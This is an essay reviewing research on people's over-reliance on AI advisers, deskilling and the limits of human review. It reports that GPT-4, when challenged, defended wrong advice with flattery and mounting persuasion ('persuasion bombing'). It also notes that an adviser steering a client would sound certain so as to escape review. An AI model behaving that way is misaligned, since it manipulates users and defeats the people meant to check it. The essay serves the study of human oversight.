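Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over contrary evidence. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) measured it in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, in which 27 radiologists graded mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists chose the correct grade about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20% of the time when it was wrong. The most experienced were correct 82% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only about 45% when it was wrong. The evidence against a wrong suggestion was in the mammograms themselves, a kind of image the radiologists read professionally.

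Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first figure one sees, whatever its source. A finance director who would have forecast 4% growth sees the adviser's figure of 12% and settles on 9%. She has rejected the adviser's figure, but it has raised her forecast by five percentage points. Anchoring is harder to notice than automation bias because the person has visibly exercised judgement.

Language models may make both problems worse. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that the models write fluently and confidently whether or not they are right, and can imitate marks of expertise such as citations and structured arguments. People with limited time then take this polish as a sign of reliability. The client can contribute by treating the system as authoritative or by letting people accept its advice with a single click.

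People also sometimes avoid a system that would have helped them, often because they have seen it make a mistake. Researchers call this algorithm aversion. A board could easily approve routine recommendations unread and then ignore the adviser for a year after one public failure.

### Consultants who did worse with AI

The best-known experiment on professionals took place in 2023 at Boston Consulting Group (BCG). In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues randomly assigned 758 BCG consultants to work without AI, with OpenAI's GPT-4, or with GPT-4 after a short training session. Some consultants had to develop and market a new product, a task that suited the model. Those with GPT-4 completed about 12% more of the work, finished about 25% faster, and received roughly 40% higher scores from graders than those without AI.

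Other consultants had to recommend which of a company's brands deserved investment. The researchers chose this case because GPT-4 tended to get it wrong. The spreadsheet was misleading unless it was combined with details from interviews with the company's staff. About 84% of the consultants without AI reached the right answer, compared with about 70% of those with GPT-4 and about 60% of those with GPT-4 and training. This was over-reliance in the strict sense, because the unaided group's results show that consultants of this kind could solve the case on their own.

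The training's effect is probably the most worrying result for companies that plan to address over-reliance with a workshop. The session lasted 30 minutes and covered the model's limitations and how to write prompts. McGlauflin (2023) reports that the researchers attributed the extra decline to overconfidence. Longer or better training might still work, but this brief session evidently increased people's confidence in using the tool more than their skill at judging it.

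According to BCG's account of the experiment, people's attempts to improve the model's output could also make it worse on tasks that suited the model. Consultants at this one firm therefore accepted poor output on some tasks and spoiled good output on others, and they couldn't easily tell which kind of task they had.

*Organization Science* published the study in March 2026 (Harvard Business School AI Institute, 2026), but the model dates from 2023, so the results are little evidence of what AI can do now. Current systems might well solve the brand case. The finding about people should stay relevant for longer, because GPT-4's wrong answers looked as good as its right ones, and an adviser that fails less often gives people even less practice in noticing its mistakes.

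### What happened when consultants challenged the model

A careful consultant who doubts an answer might ask the model to justify it. In a follow-up study of what happens next, Kate Kellogg of MIT and her colleagues analysed the conversations of 72 BCG consultants who tried to check GPT-4's work on the brand problem (Walsh, *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*). The consultants wrote 4,339 prompts, about 60 each.

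When a consultant first questioned the recommendation, GPT-4 typically produced more supporting statistics and information. If the consultant persisted, the replies added apologies, flattery and assurances of effort, but the conclusion stayed the same. Further challenges brought a wider mix of arguments, claims to credibility and friendly language. The replies might acknowledge an error but describe it as minor, or present new calculations based on the same disputed figures. The researchers call this "persuasion bombing".

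We cannot tell from the recorded conversations how many consultants would have rejected the advice if the model had answered neutrally. But the conversations do show a flaw in relying on people to question an AI adviser, a common form of human oversight. When the consultants questioned the model, it argued further for its advice and gave little independent evidence. A sycophantic model that conceded every challenge would be no better as a check, because its concessions would not indicate whether the advice was wrong. Kellogg's group recommends that people check facts outside the chat, and that companies run separate AI systems to criticise the first one's output.

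This finding may apply to a superintelligent adviser better than most findings do. GPT-4's replies persuaded consultants who had the client's data, were being paid to doubt and could have found the answer themselves. A much more capable system could make a better case for a wrong conclusion, although it might also reach fewer wrong conclusions, and training might remove the habit of defending them.

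### Entrepreneurs who chose the wrong advice

The BCG cases had answers that the researchers could mark, but real business decisions seldom do. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues therefore measured how AI advice affected revenues and profits. They recruited 640 small-business owners in Kenya and gave a randomly chosen half an assistant built on GPT-4 that they could consult over WhatsApp. It answered each question with three to five numbered recommendations and would expand on any of them. The other half received standard training guides from the International Labour Organization. The experiment ran for twelve weeks.

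The researchers found that the assistant had no detectable effect on average. It made results nearly 10% worse for the half of owners whose businesses had been doing less well beforehand, and may have made them over 15% better for the stronger half. The two effects differed by more than 0.2 standard deviations (a measure of how widely results are spread).

Stronger and weaker business owners used the assistant about as often, asked similar questions and got similar answers, but they used the answers differently. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Real AI Divide Isn’t Who Uses It Most*, the average owner received nearly two dozen suggestions. Weaker owners were more likely to carry out generic ones, such as cutting prices or buying advertising, which can reduce margins without fixing the underlying problem. Stronger owners more often chose advice that suited their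 business or adapted it to fit. One worked out how to keep the power on during blackouts, and another added gaming accessories to a cybercafé.

The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the main result, because the experimenters randomised who got the assistant but not which advice people followed. Strong owners may also differ from weak ones in other ways, such as having the cash to carry out a better idea. The experiment still counts against the claim that cheap AI advice will spread expertise to everyone who lacks it, because the assistant harmed the people who had the most to gain from expert advice.

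Selective use of advice complicates the question of whether people follow it "too readily". A shopkeeper who receives twenty suggestions and acts on four has rejected most of them, so any mistake he makes is in which four he chooses. A much stronger adviser might help by leaving out the weak suggestions or by asking about the business before recommending anything. But it would need facts that perhaps only the owner knows, and an owner who doesn't know which facts matter may not supply them.

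### Executives who forecast a share price

A more recent experiment tested managers and executives, who are closer to the likely clients of a superintelligent adviser. *AI made executives worse at stock picking* (Çelebi, 2025) summarises the study, which appeared in *Harvard Business Review*. More than 300 participants looked at a chart of Nvidia's share price and privately forecast the price one month ahead. The researchers then randomly assigned some of them to discuss the question in small groups and others to consult ChatGPT on their own, after which everyone made a second forecast.

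The executives who used ChatGPT raised their forecasts by an average of $5.11, while those who talked to each other lowered theirs by about $2.20. A month later, the ChatGPT group's second forecasts proved less accurate than their first, but discussion had made the other group's forecasts significantly more accurate. ChatGPT users also became more likely to give forecasts with decimals, which the researchers took as a sign of overconfidence.

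The experiment used only one stock, so the accuracy result depends heavily on what Nvidia's price happened to do. If it had risen faster, the optimistic forecasts would have been more accurate. Decimals are also a rough measure of confidence, since someone might copy the format of the answer on the screen. The experiment compared AI with discussion, and the ChatGPT group was forbidden to talk to colleagues. The researchers sensibly recommend using both, but they didn't test that combination. The version of ChatGPT they used also had no live market data.

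The shift towards optimism is more credible because other research has found the same fault in the models. In *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, Chen, Green and colleagues (2025) asked language models to forecast returns from past prices. The models gave too much weight to recent performance, although short-term stock returns tend to reverse. Their forecasts were also too optimistic relative to both past and future returns. Markus' Academy's *ChatGPT's Stock Return Biases* (2026) summarises a talk in which Green said that the models had these biases even though they could describe the relevant findings of behavioural finance. Better prompts reduced the tendency only modestly.

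### Do people and AI do better together?

Individual experiments can be unrepresentative, so *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 measured effects from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did much better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.23). Here, *g* is roughly the number of standard deviations between two average scores.

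The results depended on whether people or the AI did better alone. *When Combinations of Humans and A.I. are Useful* (Clark, 2024) describes an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews in which the AI alone was right 73% of the time and people alone 55%. Together they managed 69%, so people who had the final say made the AI's answers worse. In another experiment, people were better than the AI at classifying pictures of birds, by 81% to 73%, and the combination reached 90%, apparently because people knew enough to see when the AI was wrong. MIT Sloan's summary adds that combinations also did relatively well at creating content, where someone can keep the good parts of a draft and rewrite the rest.

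Most of that evidence came from older AI systems that classified things or made predictions. The successor study, *AutoAnalysis* (2026), covers many more experiments and shows the same pattern. Across 1,955 effects, people with AI outperformed people alone by *g* = 0.53. In the 171 cases where researchers had also tested the AI alone, the combination did worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone by 0.35 (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.52). The earlier figure of 0.23 lies inside that interval, so we can't conclude that the loss has grown, but there is no sign that it has disappeared.

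The comparison is harsher than it sounds for two reasons. A company must decide how to arrange the work before it knows whether its people or its AI will do better, whereas the researchers could look at the scores. Picking the higher of two noisy scores also tends to overstate how good the winner is. Results vary widely between experiments, and more than 90% of that variation reflects differences between the experiments rather than chance, so the average is a poor guide to any particular department.

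Even so, the result matters for the proposal that AI should recommend and people should decide. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes several levels of success for human oversight. A person may take over when the system reaches its limits, or detect and correct individual errors. The most demanding level is synergy, at which people and AI together outperform either alone. Synergy has been hardest to achieve when the AI outperforms its reviewers, as a superintelligent adviser would by a wide margin.

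### How good a reviewer has to be

We can work out when a human reviewer improves on the adviser. Suppose an adviser makes 1,000 recommendations and 95% are right, so 950 are right and 50 are wrong. Reviewers correct a share *s* of the wrong ones. They also reverse a share *f* of the right ones and so replace good decisions with bad ones. After review, the share of right decisions is

0.95 × (1 − *f*) + 0.05 × *s*.

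The adviser is right 95% of the time, so there is 19 times as much good advice as bad. Review improves on that 95% only if 0.05 × *s* is greater than 0.95 × *f*, which means reviewers must be more than 19 times as likely to correct a given piece of bad advice (*s*) as to overturn a given piece of good advice (*f*).

Suppose the reviewers catch half of the errors, which would be impressive given how the consultants did. If they also wrongly reverse 2% of the good advice, they correct 25 decisions and spoil 19, and accuracy rises from 95% to 95.6%. If they wrongly reverse 5%, they correct the same 25 but spoil between 47 and 48, and accuracy falls to 92.8%. A few more mistaken objections per hundred good recommendations are therefore enough to make review harmful instead of useful.

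If the adviser's accuracy improves to 99%, *s* must be more than 99 times *f*, and at 99.9% it must be more than 999 times *f*. The reviewers who raised a 95% adviser to 95.6% would now lower a 99% adviser to about 97.5%, even if they were just as careful as before.

| Adviser's accuracy | *s* must exceed *f* by a factor of | Accuracy after review (*s* = 50%, *f* = 2%) | Accuracy after review (*s* = 50%, *f* = 5%) |
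|---|---|---|---|
| 73% | 2.7 | 85.0% | 82.9% |
| 95% | 19 | 95.6% | 92.8% |
| 99% | 99 | 97.5% | 94.6% |

The 73% in the top row is the accuracy of the AI that detected fake hotel reviews. To match that accuracy, people needed to be only 2.7 times as likely to overturn a wrong answer from the AI as a right one. They still fell short, and people and the AI together scored 69%.

Review raises accuracy only if reviewers correct more errors than they introduce. A client can estimate whether they do by following up the cases in which reviewers overruled the adviser, provided it eventually learns who was right. This is often possible for sales forecasts but rarely for mergers. To estimate how many errors reviewers miss, the client could insert recommendations it knows are wrong and count how many the reviewers approve.

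A superintelligent adviser would probably make the condition harder to meet. It would make fewer errors, which raises the ratio the reviewers need, and its remaining errors would be harder to see, which lowers the share they catch. The reviewers might respond by objecting less, which would also lower *f*. But if they stop objecting altogether, accuracy is the same as the adviser's alone, and the client is paying reviewers only to sign off.

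People can still meet the condition when they know something the adviser does not. A director who has heard that a key supplier's owner is about to retire may have good reason to reject a contract that looked excellent in the data, even if she could not reproduce the analysis. Clients would therefore do better to ask reviewers what they know that the adviser wasn't told than to ask whether the recommendation seems right. People can also meet the condition when the adviser has misunderstood what the client wants, because a flawless plan for the wrong goal counts as an error here.

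### Why rare disasters can still justify review

An accuracy rate counts every mistake equally, even though some mistakes cost a company far more than others. The 99% accurate adviser discussed earlier makes 10 errors in 1,000 recommendations. Nine of them would cost $10,000 each, but the tenth would release a contaminated batch of medicine and cost $10 million. Without review, the client would lose $10.09 million.

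The reviewers, who catch half of all errors and wrongly reverse 2% of good advice, would spoil about 20 good decisions. If each wrong reversal costs $10,000, that adds about $200,000 in losses. But the reviewers would also have an even chance of stopping the disaster. The client would be wrong more often with the review than without it, but its expected losses would fall by nearly half, to about $5.2 million.

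This depends on whether the reviewers can catch the particular error that matters. If they catch half of the ordinary mistakes but never the contaminated batch, the expected total is about $10.2 million, which is worse than with no review. A firm should therefore be careful about taking comfort from a reviewer's good record on routine decisions. Overruling the adviser can also cause a disaster, for example if it recommends a product recall and a manager refuses in order to protect the quarter's sales.

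Some evidence suggests that AI's serious errors cluster in unusual conditions. heise online's *AI as boss* reports an experiment at the University of Cambridge's business school that compared OpenAI's GPT-4o with 344 human decision-makers in making strategic decisions for a company. GPT-4o did better on many measures but coped badly with unexpected events. GPT-4o is an old model, and a superintelligence should by definition handle surprises better than people do. For weaker advisers, the result suggests that reviewers should focus on decisions that are irreversible or made in unusual circumstances, and leave routine ones unreviewed.

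Concentrating review in this way also reduces the harm it does, because reviewers have fewer chances to spoil good advice. The illusion of human control, as Gaube and colleagues call it, remains a danger. If the organisation makes a person responsible for preventing a disaster but doesn't give her the time or information to recognise it, her review does nothing to prevent the disaster and only gives the organisation someone to blame.

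### Do explanations help?

The evidence is disappointing for the obvious remedy of having the adviser explain itself so that people can see when its reasoning is bad. Vaccaro and her colleagues found no significant difference between experiments in which the AI explained its answers and those in which it didn't. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) found in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was right, which, in the terms used above, means that explanations lowered both *s* and *f*.

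Explanations can reduce over-reliance on AI when they make an answer much easier to check. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, had people solve mazes with an AI's help. An explanation that people could verify at a glance reduced over-reliance in difficult mazes. When checking the explanation took as much effort as solving the maze, people had little reason to check it.

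A business adviser could apply this by naming the two or three facts its recommendation depends on and saying where to find them. "This works only if the Rotterdam lease can be broken before March" gives a manager something to look up, unlike five pages on strategic fit. A superintelligent adviser may base some recommendations on thousands of small considerations, and any short explanation would then be a simplification written by the system the reader is supposed to be checking.

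### Does stated uncertainty help?

An adviser could also indicate how sure it is. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions using an AI search tool. When the tool expressed uncertainty in the first person, people agreed with it less often and answered more accurately, although some over-reliance remained.

Reviewers could be much more useful if the adviser marked the recommendations it doubted. In the earlier example, the adviser makes 50 errors in 1,000 recommendations and reviewers wrongly reverse 5% of its good advice. When they review everything, accuracy falls from 95% to 92.8%. Now suppose the adviser marks 100 recommendations as doubtful, and these include 40 of its 50 errors. If the reviewers check only those 100, they correct 20 errors and spoil 3 good recommendations, which raises accuracy to 96.7%. The reviewers are no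 more skilled than before, but they now improve accuracy because the adviser has told them where to look.

Reviewing the recommendations that an adviser marks as doubtful works only if it marks the right ones, and Ibrahim and colleagues say that current language models cannot yet express uncertainty reliably. The method is also weakest against the errors a client should fear most, because an adviser that is confidently wrong won't mark its recommendation as doubtful, and one that was steering the client would have a reason to sound certain. Reviewers would then skip the recommendations that needed review. A client could guard against this by also reviewing a small random sample of the confident recommendations.

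### Does it help to decide before seeing the advice?

People who must record their own judgement before seeing the adviser's cannot simply adopt it, and they have something to compare it with. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this with 199 people choosing healthier ingredients for meals. Some saw the AI's suggestion at once, with or without an explanation. Others had to decide first, wait, or ask for the suggestion. These requirements reduced over-reliance compared with showing an explanation. But people tended to dislike the designs that helped the most, and the benefits went mainly to those who already enjoy demanding thought.

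Committing to a forecast before consulting an AI may get people to form their own view, but it does not stop them from abandoning a good one when they read a confident and detailed answer. In the Nvidia experiment, every executive first made a private forecast, and those who then consulted ChatGPT still moved, on average, in the wrong direction.

The executives who talked to each other also committed to an answer first, and they improved. A client could copy more of that arrangement by having several people record their judgements independently, compare them with the adviser's, and argue about the differences before anyone revises. The client could then at least see when everyone had moved towards the adviser's view. The process is expensive, because the client must pay people for analysis it bought the adviser to replace, so most companies would probably reserve it for a few large decisions.

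A decision-maker who stuck to her first judgement against a superintelligent adviser's recommendation would usually be wrong. That judgement would still have some use as a record of what she knew and wanted before the advice influenced her. If she had written down that the company must keep its only factory in a particular town, and later approved a plan to close it, someone could ask what changed her mind.

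## What does an organisation lose by relying on the adviser for years?

The BCG consultants who followed GPT-4's advice and chose the wrong brand could have solved the case alone, because they had learned their trade before such models existed. Consultants who had worked with an AI adviser for ten years might not be able to. An organisation that relies on an adviser for that long risks three kinds of loss. Its experienced staff may lose skills they no longer practise (deskilling). It may have no trained successors, because juniors no longer do the work their seniors learned from. It may also become unable in practice to stop using the adviser, even if its contract allows it to. These losses can occur separately. A bank's credit officers may be as skilled as ever although it has trained nobody to replace them, or a bank may have excellent staff who cannot approve a loan because the supplier's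 software holds all the records.

The invented board used earlier to illustrate real authority can also illustrate dependence. Its staff found the best project 60% of the time, and its adviser preferred that project in 80% of cases. The board's expected payoff was 0.92 with the adviser and 0.60 without it, assuming the board did nothing when its staff failed. Losing the adviser would therefore lower the payoff by 0.32. Now suppose the staff's success rate falls to 5% for lack of practice. The expected payoff becomes 0.81 with the adviser and 0.05 without it, so losing the adviser would lower it by 0.76, even though the adviser is no better than before.

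### The irony of automation

In 1983 Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation". The more an automated system can do, the less its operators practise and the less they know about what is going on, so they are least ready to step in when it matters most. For example, a bank's adviser might handle the ordinary loan applications and pass the strange ones to a credit officer, who would then have to judge the hardest cases without the ordinary ones that used to give her regular practice.

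Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that the same thing is happening to people who supervise AI agents. In their words, "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent's user has to pursue her own task while judging the agent's plans and actions, which arrive faster than she can read them. After enough requests for permission, she starts approving them without paying attention. She also spends less time looking for evidence and comparing explanations, so she gets worse at both and notices fewer errors. Developers may make this worse if they count users' approvals as successes when training the next version. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training will favour confident summaries and oversimplified plans, which make later users even less careful.

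This position paper connects existing research, and the evidence for the steps in its argument is uneven. Decades of research support the claim that people who passively monitor automated systems lose track of what is happening. Some of the reports of people losing attention with AI agents are blog posts, and one is an anonymous Reddit comment. Mitchell and her colleagues present the training loop only as a possibility.

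Their argument applies to advisers with some changes. A board that considers four acquisitions a year will not tire of approving them, but it gets very little practice. Bainbridge's operators had to take over when the machine reached its limits, whereas people using a superintelligent adviser would need to step in mainly when it was unavailable, pursued the wrong goal or lacked a fact that only they knew.

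### Do experienced people lose their skills?

The best-known field evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a study of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025). In the three months before the centres introduced AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies. In the three months afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 colonoscopies they performed without AI, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

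The fall is probably not due to chance, but it may not be due to AI either. The study was not randomised, so differences in the patients, the season or some other change at the centres could account for part of it.

A newer trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such fall. It followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. It measured the share of examinations in which doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm, a less established measure than the share in which they found an adenoma. Among the six experienced doctors, this rate was 28.3% before AI and 27.2% after its removal; three improved and three got worse. The seven less experienced doctors went from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then to 36.3% without it. After adjustment for differences between patients,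 their final rate was about the same as their first.

The Norwegian trial does not show that the Polish result was wrong. Its margin of error for the experienced doctors still allows a true fall to about 23%. Those doctors also found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have come to rely on it. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may disappear once the AI is gone. If so, a firm that gave up its adviser might recover, but a manager who still used the adviser and checked one recommendation in twenty would be checking while her skills were at their weakest.

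*From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (Ehsan, Passi and colleagues, 2026) reports similar concerns from staff who plan radiotherapy with AI. They described getting worse at planning by hand and at checking quality. One physicist said, "I always check the AI, and sometimes doubt myself even when I disagree." Interviews can reveal a loss of confidence that detection rates would miss, but they cannot measure how much skill anyone has lost. The study is also not fully independent support for Mitchell's argument, since Passi is an author of both papers.

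Spotting a polyp is a quick visual judgement that doctors make hundreds of times, so we can learn little from the colonoscopy studies about corporate strategy or the choice of a research programme. Aviation may be a closer comparison. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes research which found that automation left pilots' manual skills largely intact but weakened their ability to keep track of a situation, diagnose a failure and decide what to do next. Managers need those abilities too. But the paper describes the field evidence on AI deskilling as one contested observational study, a precedent from aviation and some small or correlational findings. No study seems to have measured executives' or scientists' judgement before and after years of AI advice.

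### Do people still learn the skill in the first place?

Researchers can study learning in less time, so the experiments on it are stronger. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 mostly junior software engineers to build two features with Trio, a programming library none of them knew. The researchers randomly chose which engineers could use an AI assistant that would write the correct code on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

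The engineers who had used AI averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for those who had worked by hand. The gap was largest on questions about finding and diagnosing errors, which is much of what an overseer does. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance. Anthropic, which published the results, sells coding assistants, so it had no commercial reason to want this outcome.

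Scores seemed to depend on how people used the assistant. The seven engineers who asked it only conceptual questions averaged 65%, nearly as much as those without AI, while the four who had it write everything averaged 39%. But the engineers chose their own approach, so the more capable or curious ones may simply have asked better questions.

Because the experiment was randomised, it is good evidence that access to AI lowered the quiz scores. It is much weaker evidence of lasting harm, because the quiz came straight after a task of about half an hour. The participants were also learning something new, so the result applies better to a graduate trainee than to a finance director with twenty years' experience.

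*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reviews similar experiments, with mixed results. In one, about a thousand high-school students practised mathematics. Those with an ordinary GPT-4 tutor scored 48% better in practice than students without AI, but 17% worse in a later exam without the tutor. A version that gave hints instead of solutions raised practice scores even more and caused no detectable loss in the exam. By contrast, *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) found that access to AI raised students' unaided test scores, and that a smaller gain remained a week later.

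Fan thinks the results may depend on whether the person or the AI does the thinking, but nobody has tested this directly by random assignment. Fan also concludes that no existing study can show whether AI is eroding skills across a whole population, because the experiments are small and the large datasets on AI use do not measure what people can do without it.

A company could easily miss this loss of skill if it sees only the work its staff do with AI. In the logic-puzzle experiment of *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people's scores while they used AI overestimated how well they did later without it. Those who had asked for help later solved 3.42 items a minute on their own, compared with 3.86 for those who had not, although weaker solvers may have been more likely to ask. A firm that promotes trainees for their AI-assisted reports would not know which of them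 could tell a good report from a bad one.

### Where would successors come from?

Managers may also stop hiring trainees. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026) describes an experiment in which managers considered using AI instead of hiring another entry-level employee. Their willingness to do so was 0.54 points lower on a five-point scale when the work needed judgement and knowledge of the context. This preference is sensible, but juniors often learn to handle complex tasks by doing simple ones first.

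The labour market gives some cause for concern. *The Tragedy of the Cognitive Commons* (2026) cites research showing that in the American occupations most exposed to AI, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by 16% relative to other workers between October 2022 and September 2025. The paper acknowledges that this does not show expertise collapsing in any profession. The data could hardly show that yet, because those young people would not have become senior for years.

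Suppose a firm has 20 senior analysts, one retires each year, and it takes eight years to train a replacement. The firm now stops hiring juniors. For eight years nothing seems to change, because people already in training fill each vacancy. Then the firm loses one senior analyst a year. If it becomes worried in year 12, when it has 16 left, and starts hiring juniors again, the first new recruits will not be ready until year 20, when it will have only eight senior analysts. It could hire from competitors, unless they had also stopped training juniors.

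An organisation can lose successors without cutting junior jobs. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) presents a mathematical model in which novices pick up practical knowledge by working beside experts. Automating entry-level work raises output at first, but it can slow growth later if fewer novices work beside the best experts, even when the number of novices in work stays the same. If technology instead lets the best experts teach more novices, knowledge spreads faster. A firm could use an adviser in either way, and the model doesn't show which is more common.

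A little evidence suggests that training with AI can help. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI later performed better colonoscopies than those who had trained conventionally. But the study was retrospective and included only six doctors, so differences between individuals could easily explain the result.

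### Can an organisation keep its people in practice?

Mitchell and colleagues propose six kinds of remedy. Few have direct evidence that they preserve skill over years.

| Remedy | What a client might do | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate friction | Have managers record a view before seeing the advice | Reduced over-reliance in the food-choice experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, over a short period |
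| Decision design | Ask for human approval only where it needs judgement, and group related decisions | Mostly design guidance, some of it from a website with no named author |
| Monitoring of reviewers | Plant known errors, or check whether reviews get shorter as decisions get harder | Airports use planted threats to test baggage screeners, but this detects lapses and does not restore skill |
| Training and exercises | Have staff regularly do the work without AI | Widely recommended, but without a long-term trial behind it |
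| Workload | Schedule breaks, and rotate people between assisted and unaided work | Older research on attention and on monitoring automated systems |
| Role design | Keep reviewers separate from people who gain from approval | An argument about incentives, with no experiment behind it |

They warn that the monitoring of reviewers can become workplace surveillance, and that people may learn to satisfy the measure. A manager who knows her employer times her reviews can leave the document open without reading it.

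The most direct remedy for deskilling is regular work without the adviser. *Shaping the Future of AI in Organ Transplantation*, a position paper of the European Society for Organ Transplantation, recommends periodic "AI-off" practice but does not establish how much is enough.

Letting staff practise by making real decisions unaided becomes harder to justify as advisers improve. Suppose a bank makes 1,000 credit decisions, and its adviser is right 95% of the time and its officers 80%. If the officers take 100 of the decisions alone, the expected number of mistakes rises from 50 to 65. With an adviser that is right 99.9% of the time, it rises from 1 to about 21, so practice would cause nearly all the bank's mistakes. The bank could avoid these extra mistakes by paying officers to practise on copies of real cases without acting on their decisions. The officers could then compare their answers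 with the adviser's and with what happened.

Another option is for the adviser to give an explanation without a recommendation. Gajos and Mamykina tested this with 221 people in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (2022), and repeated the experiment with 270 more. People who saw only the explanation had to reach their own conclusion, and they learned more than people who received minimal feedback. An adviser could set out how an acquisition would affect debt, staff and customers, and leave the directors to decide. This might keep them in practice over many decisions, though the experiments did not follow anyone for that long. However, clients would not get a recommendation, which is what many of them are paying for.

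### Could the client stop using the adviser?

The power to replace an adviser gives a board some authority, but only if the organisation could function during the change. Interruptions to AI services provide a partial test. *AIDA* (2026) compiled a registry of 709 disruptions at 17 AI suppliers and compared it with trading activity on the Ethereum blockchain. In hours when OpenAI's services were down, traders created new trading programs at 68% of the usual rate (95% confidence interval 48% to 94%). Simultaneous failures at cloud providers did not explain the fall. AI outages did not affect trading by existing programs, and in a separate daily analysis, releases of new programs recovered by the third day.

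A short outage of the adviser seems to delay new work without stopping what is already running. Most advice to a board could also wait three days. But an outage of a few hours cannot show what would happen if the adviser never came back, because people who expect a service to return have little reason to rebuild a way of working without it.

Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT in spring 2023 lasted longer, but studies of its effects found conflicting results. According to *Beyond Code* (2025), novice software developers' productivity fell by 15.2% and had not fully recovered four weeks after the ban ended, while more experienced developers were not significantly affected. *AI and jobs* (2025) describes a study by Kreitmeir and Raschky in which less experienced developers produced more and better work without ChatGPT. The studies measured experience and output differently, which may explain part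 of the conflict. ChatGPT had been available for less than half a year at the time, so neither study could include people who had relied on it for long.

An outage will probably end, but the loss may be permanent if a regulator bans an adviser, or its supplier withdraws it or refuses to serve a particular client. The client could turn to a second supplier if it had kept its records and the reasons for past decisions in a form that another system could use. If every adviser of that strength were unavailable, the client would need people who could run its essential work, perhaps badly, for as long as necessary. It can only find out whether it has such people by trying to work without the adviser, which is the purpose of exit tests.

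Dependence can be expensive even if the service never fails. Suppose a rival charges the same fee as the present supplier, but switching to it would cost the client $15 million. Over a five-year contract, the present supplier could raise its fee by up to $3 million a year before the client would save money by switching. The client could also threaten to do without an adviser, but that threat becomes less credible the better the adviser is compared with the client's own staff.

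### Organisations have given up skills before

Most companies no longer employ anyone who could do their accounts by hand, and few regret it. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* weighs the limited evidence of AI deskilling against a large body of research on earlier technologies that suggests the opposite. People also gain skills from AI. For *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (2026), researchers asked 331 software developers at Microsoft what AI let them do that they could not do before. About 37% described work that had been beyond their reach, and 12% described new kinds of work, such as directing AI agents. These are self-reports from employees of a company that sells AI, and people who can produce something with AI may not be able to judge it. Even so, losing one skill may free people to learn another.

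Giving up arithmetic was safe because anyone can check a calculator with another calculator, many companies make them, and the accountant still has to know which numbers to add. An AI adviser may take over that judgement too. Fan points out that when earlier machines took over simpler mental work, schools moved on to teaching the harder kinds. Students now hand much of the harder work to AI as well. In a study of about 575,000 student conversations with Anthropic's Claude, students most often delegated creating and analysing.

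If a superintelligent adviser were reliable and always available, staff might need to forecast demand themselves as rarely as they now need to do long division by hand. An organisation could sensibly let that skill go. It would have more reason to keep the skills it needs to decide what it wants, to notice facts the adviser lacks, and, if it lost the adviser, to keep essential work going until it found a replacement.

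### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument about dependence from single organisations to whole societies. It argues that economies and governments serve people for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, for example by voting, going on strike and choosing what to buy. Institutions also depend on human labour and thought, so they do badly if they neglect the people who supply them. If AI replaces that labour and thought, institutions lose the second reason to serve people, and people have less power to steer them. A state funded by taxes on AI profits, for instance, has less reason to represent its citizens than one funded by taxes on their wages.

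People could lose influence over the economy without any AI rebelling. Companies that insist on close human oversight may lose to competitors that hand more decisions to AI. The companies that grow richer from AI can then use their money to influence politics and culture in favour of more AI. Kulveit and colleagues therefore think it is not enough to make each system do what its designers intend. In the milder outcome they describe, people lose this influence but remain wealthy. In the worst, people can no longer obtain basic necessities, and humanity may die out.

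One objection is that institutions already serve many people whose labour they do not need, such as pensioners and the severely ill. Laws, votes and ordinary sympathy protect them. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that these protections exist in societies where most voters work. They also say that nobody has ever seen a society that does not depend on human labour, which means there is no direct evidence for their prediction either. In their own figures, labour's share of American national income has stayed near 60% for over a century.

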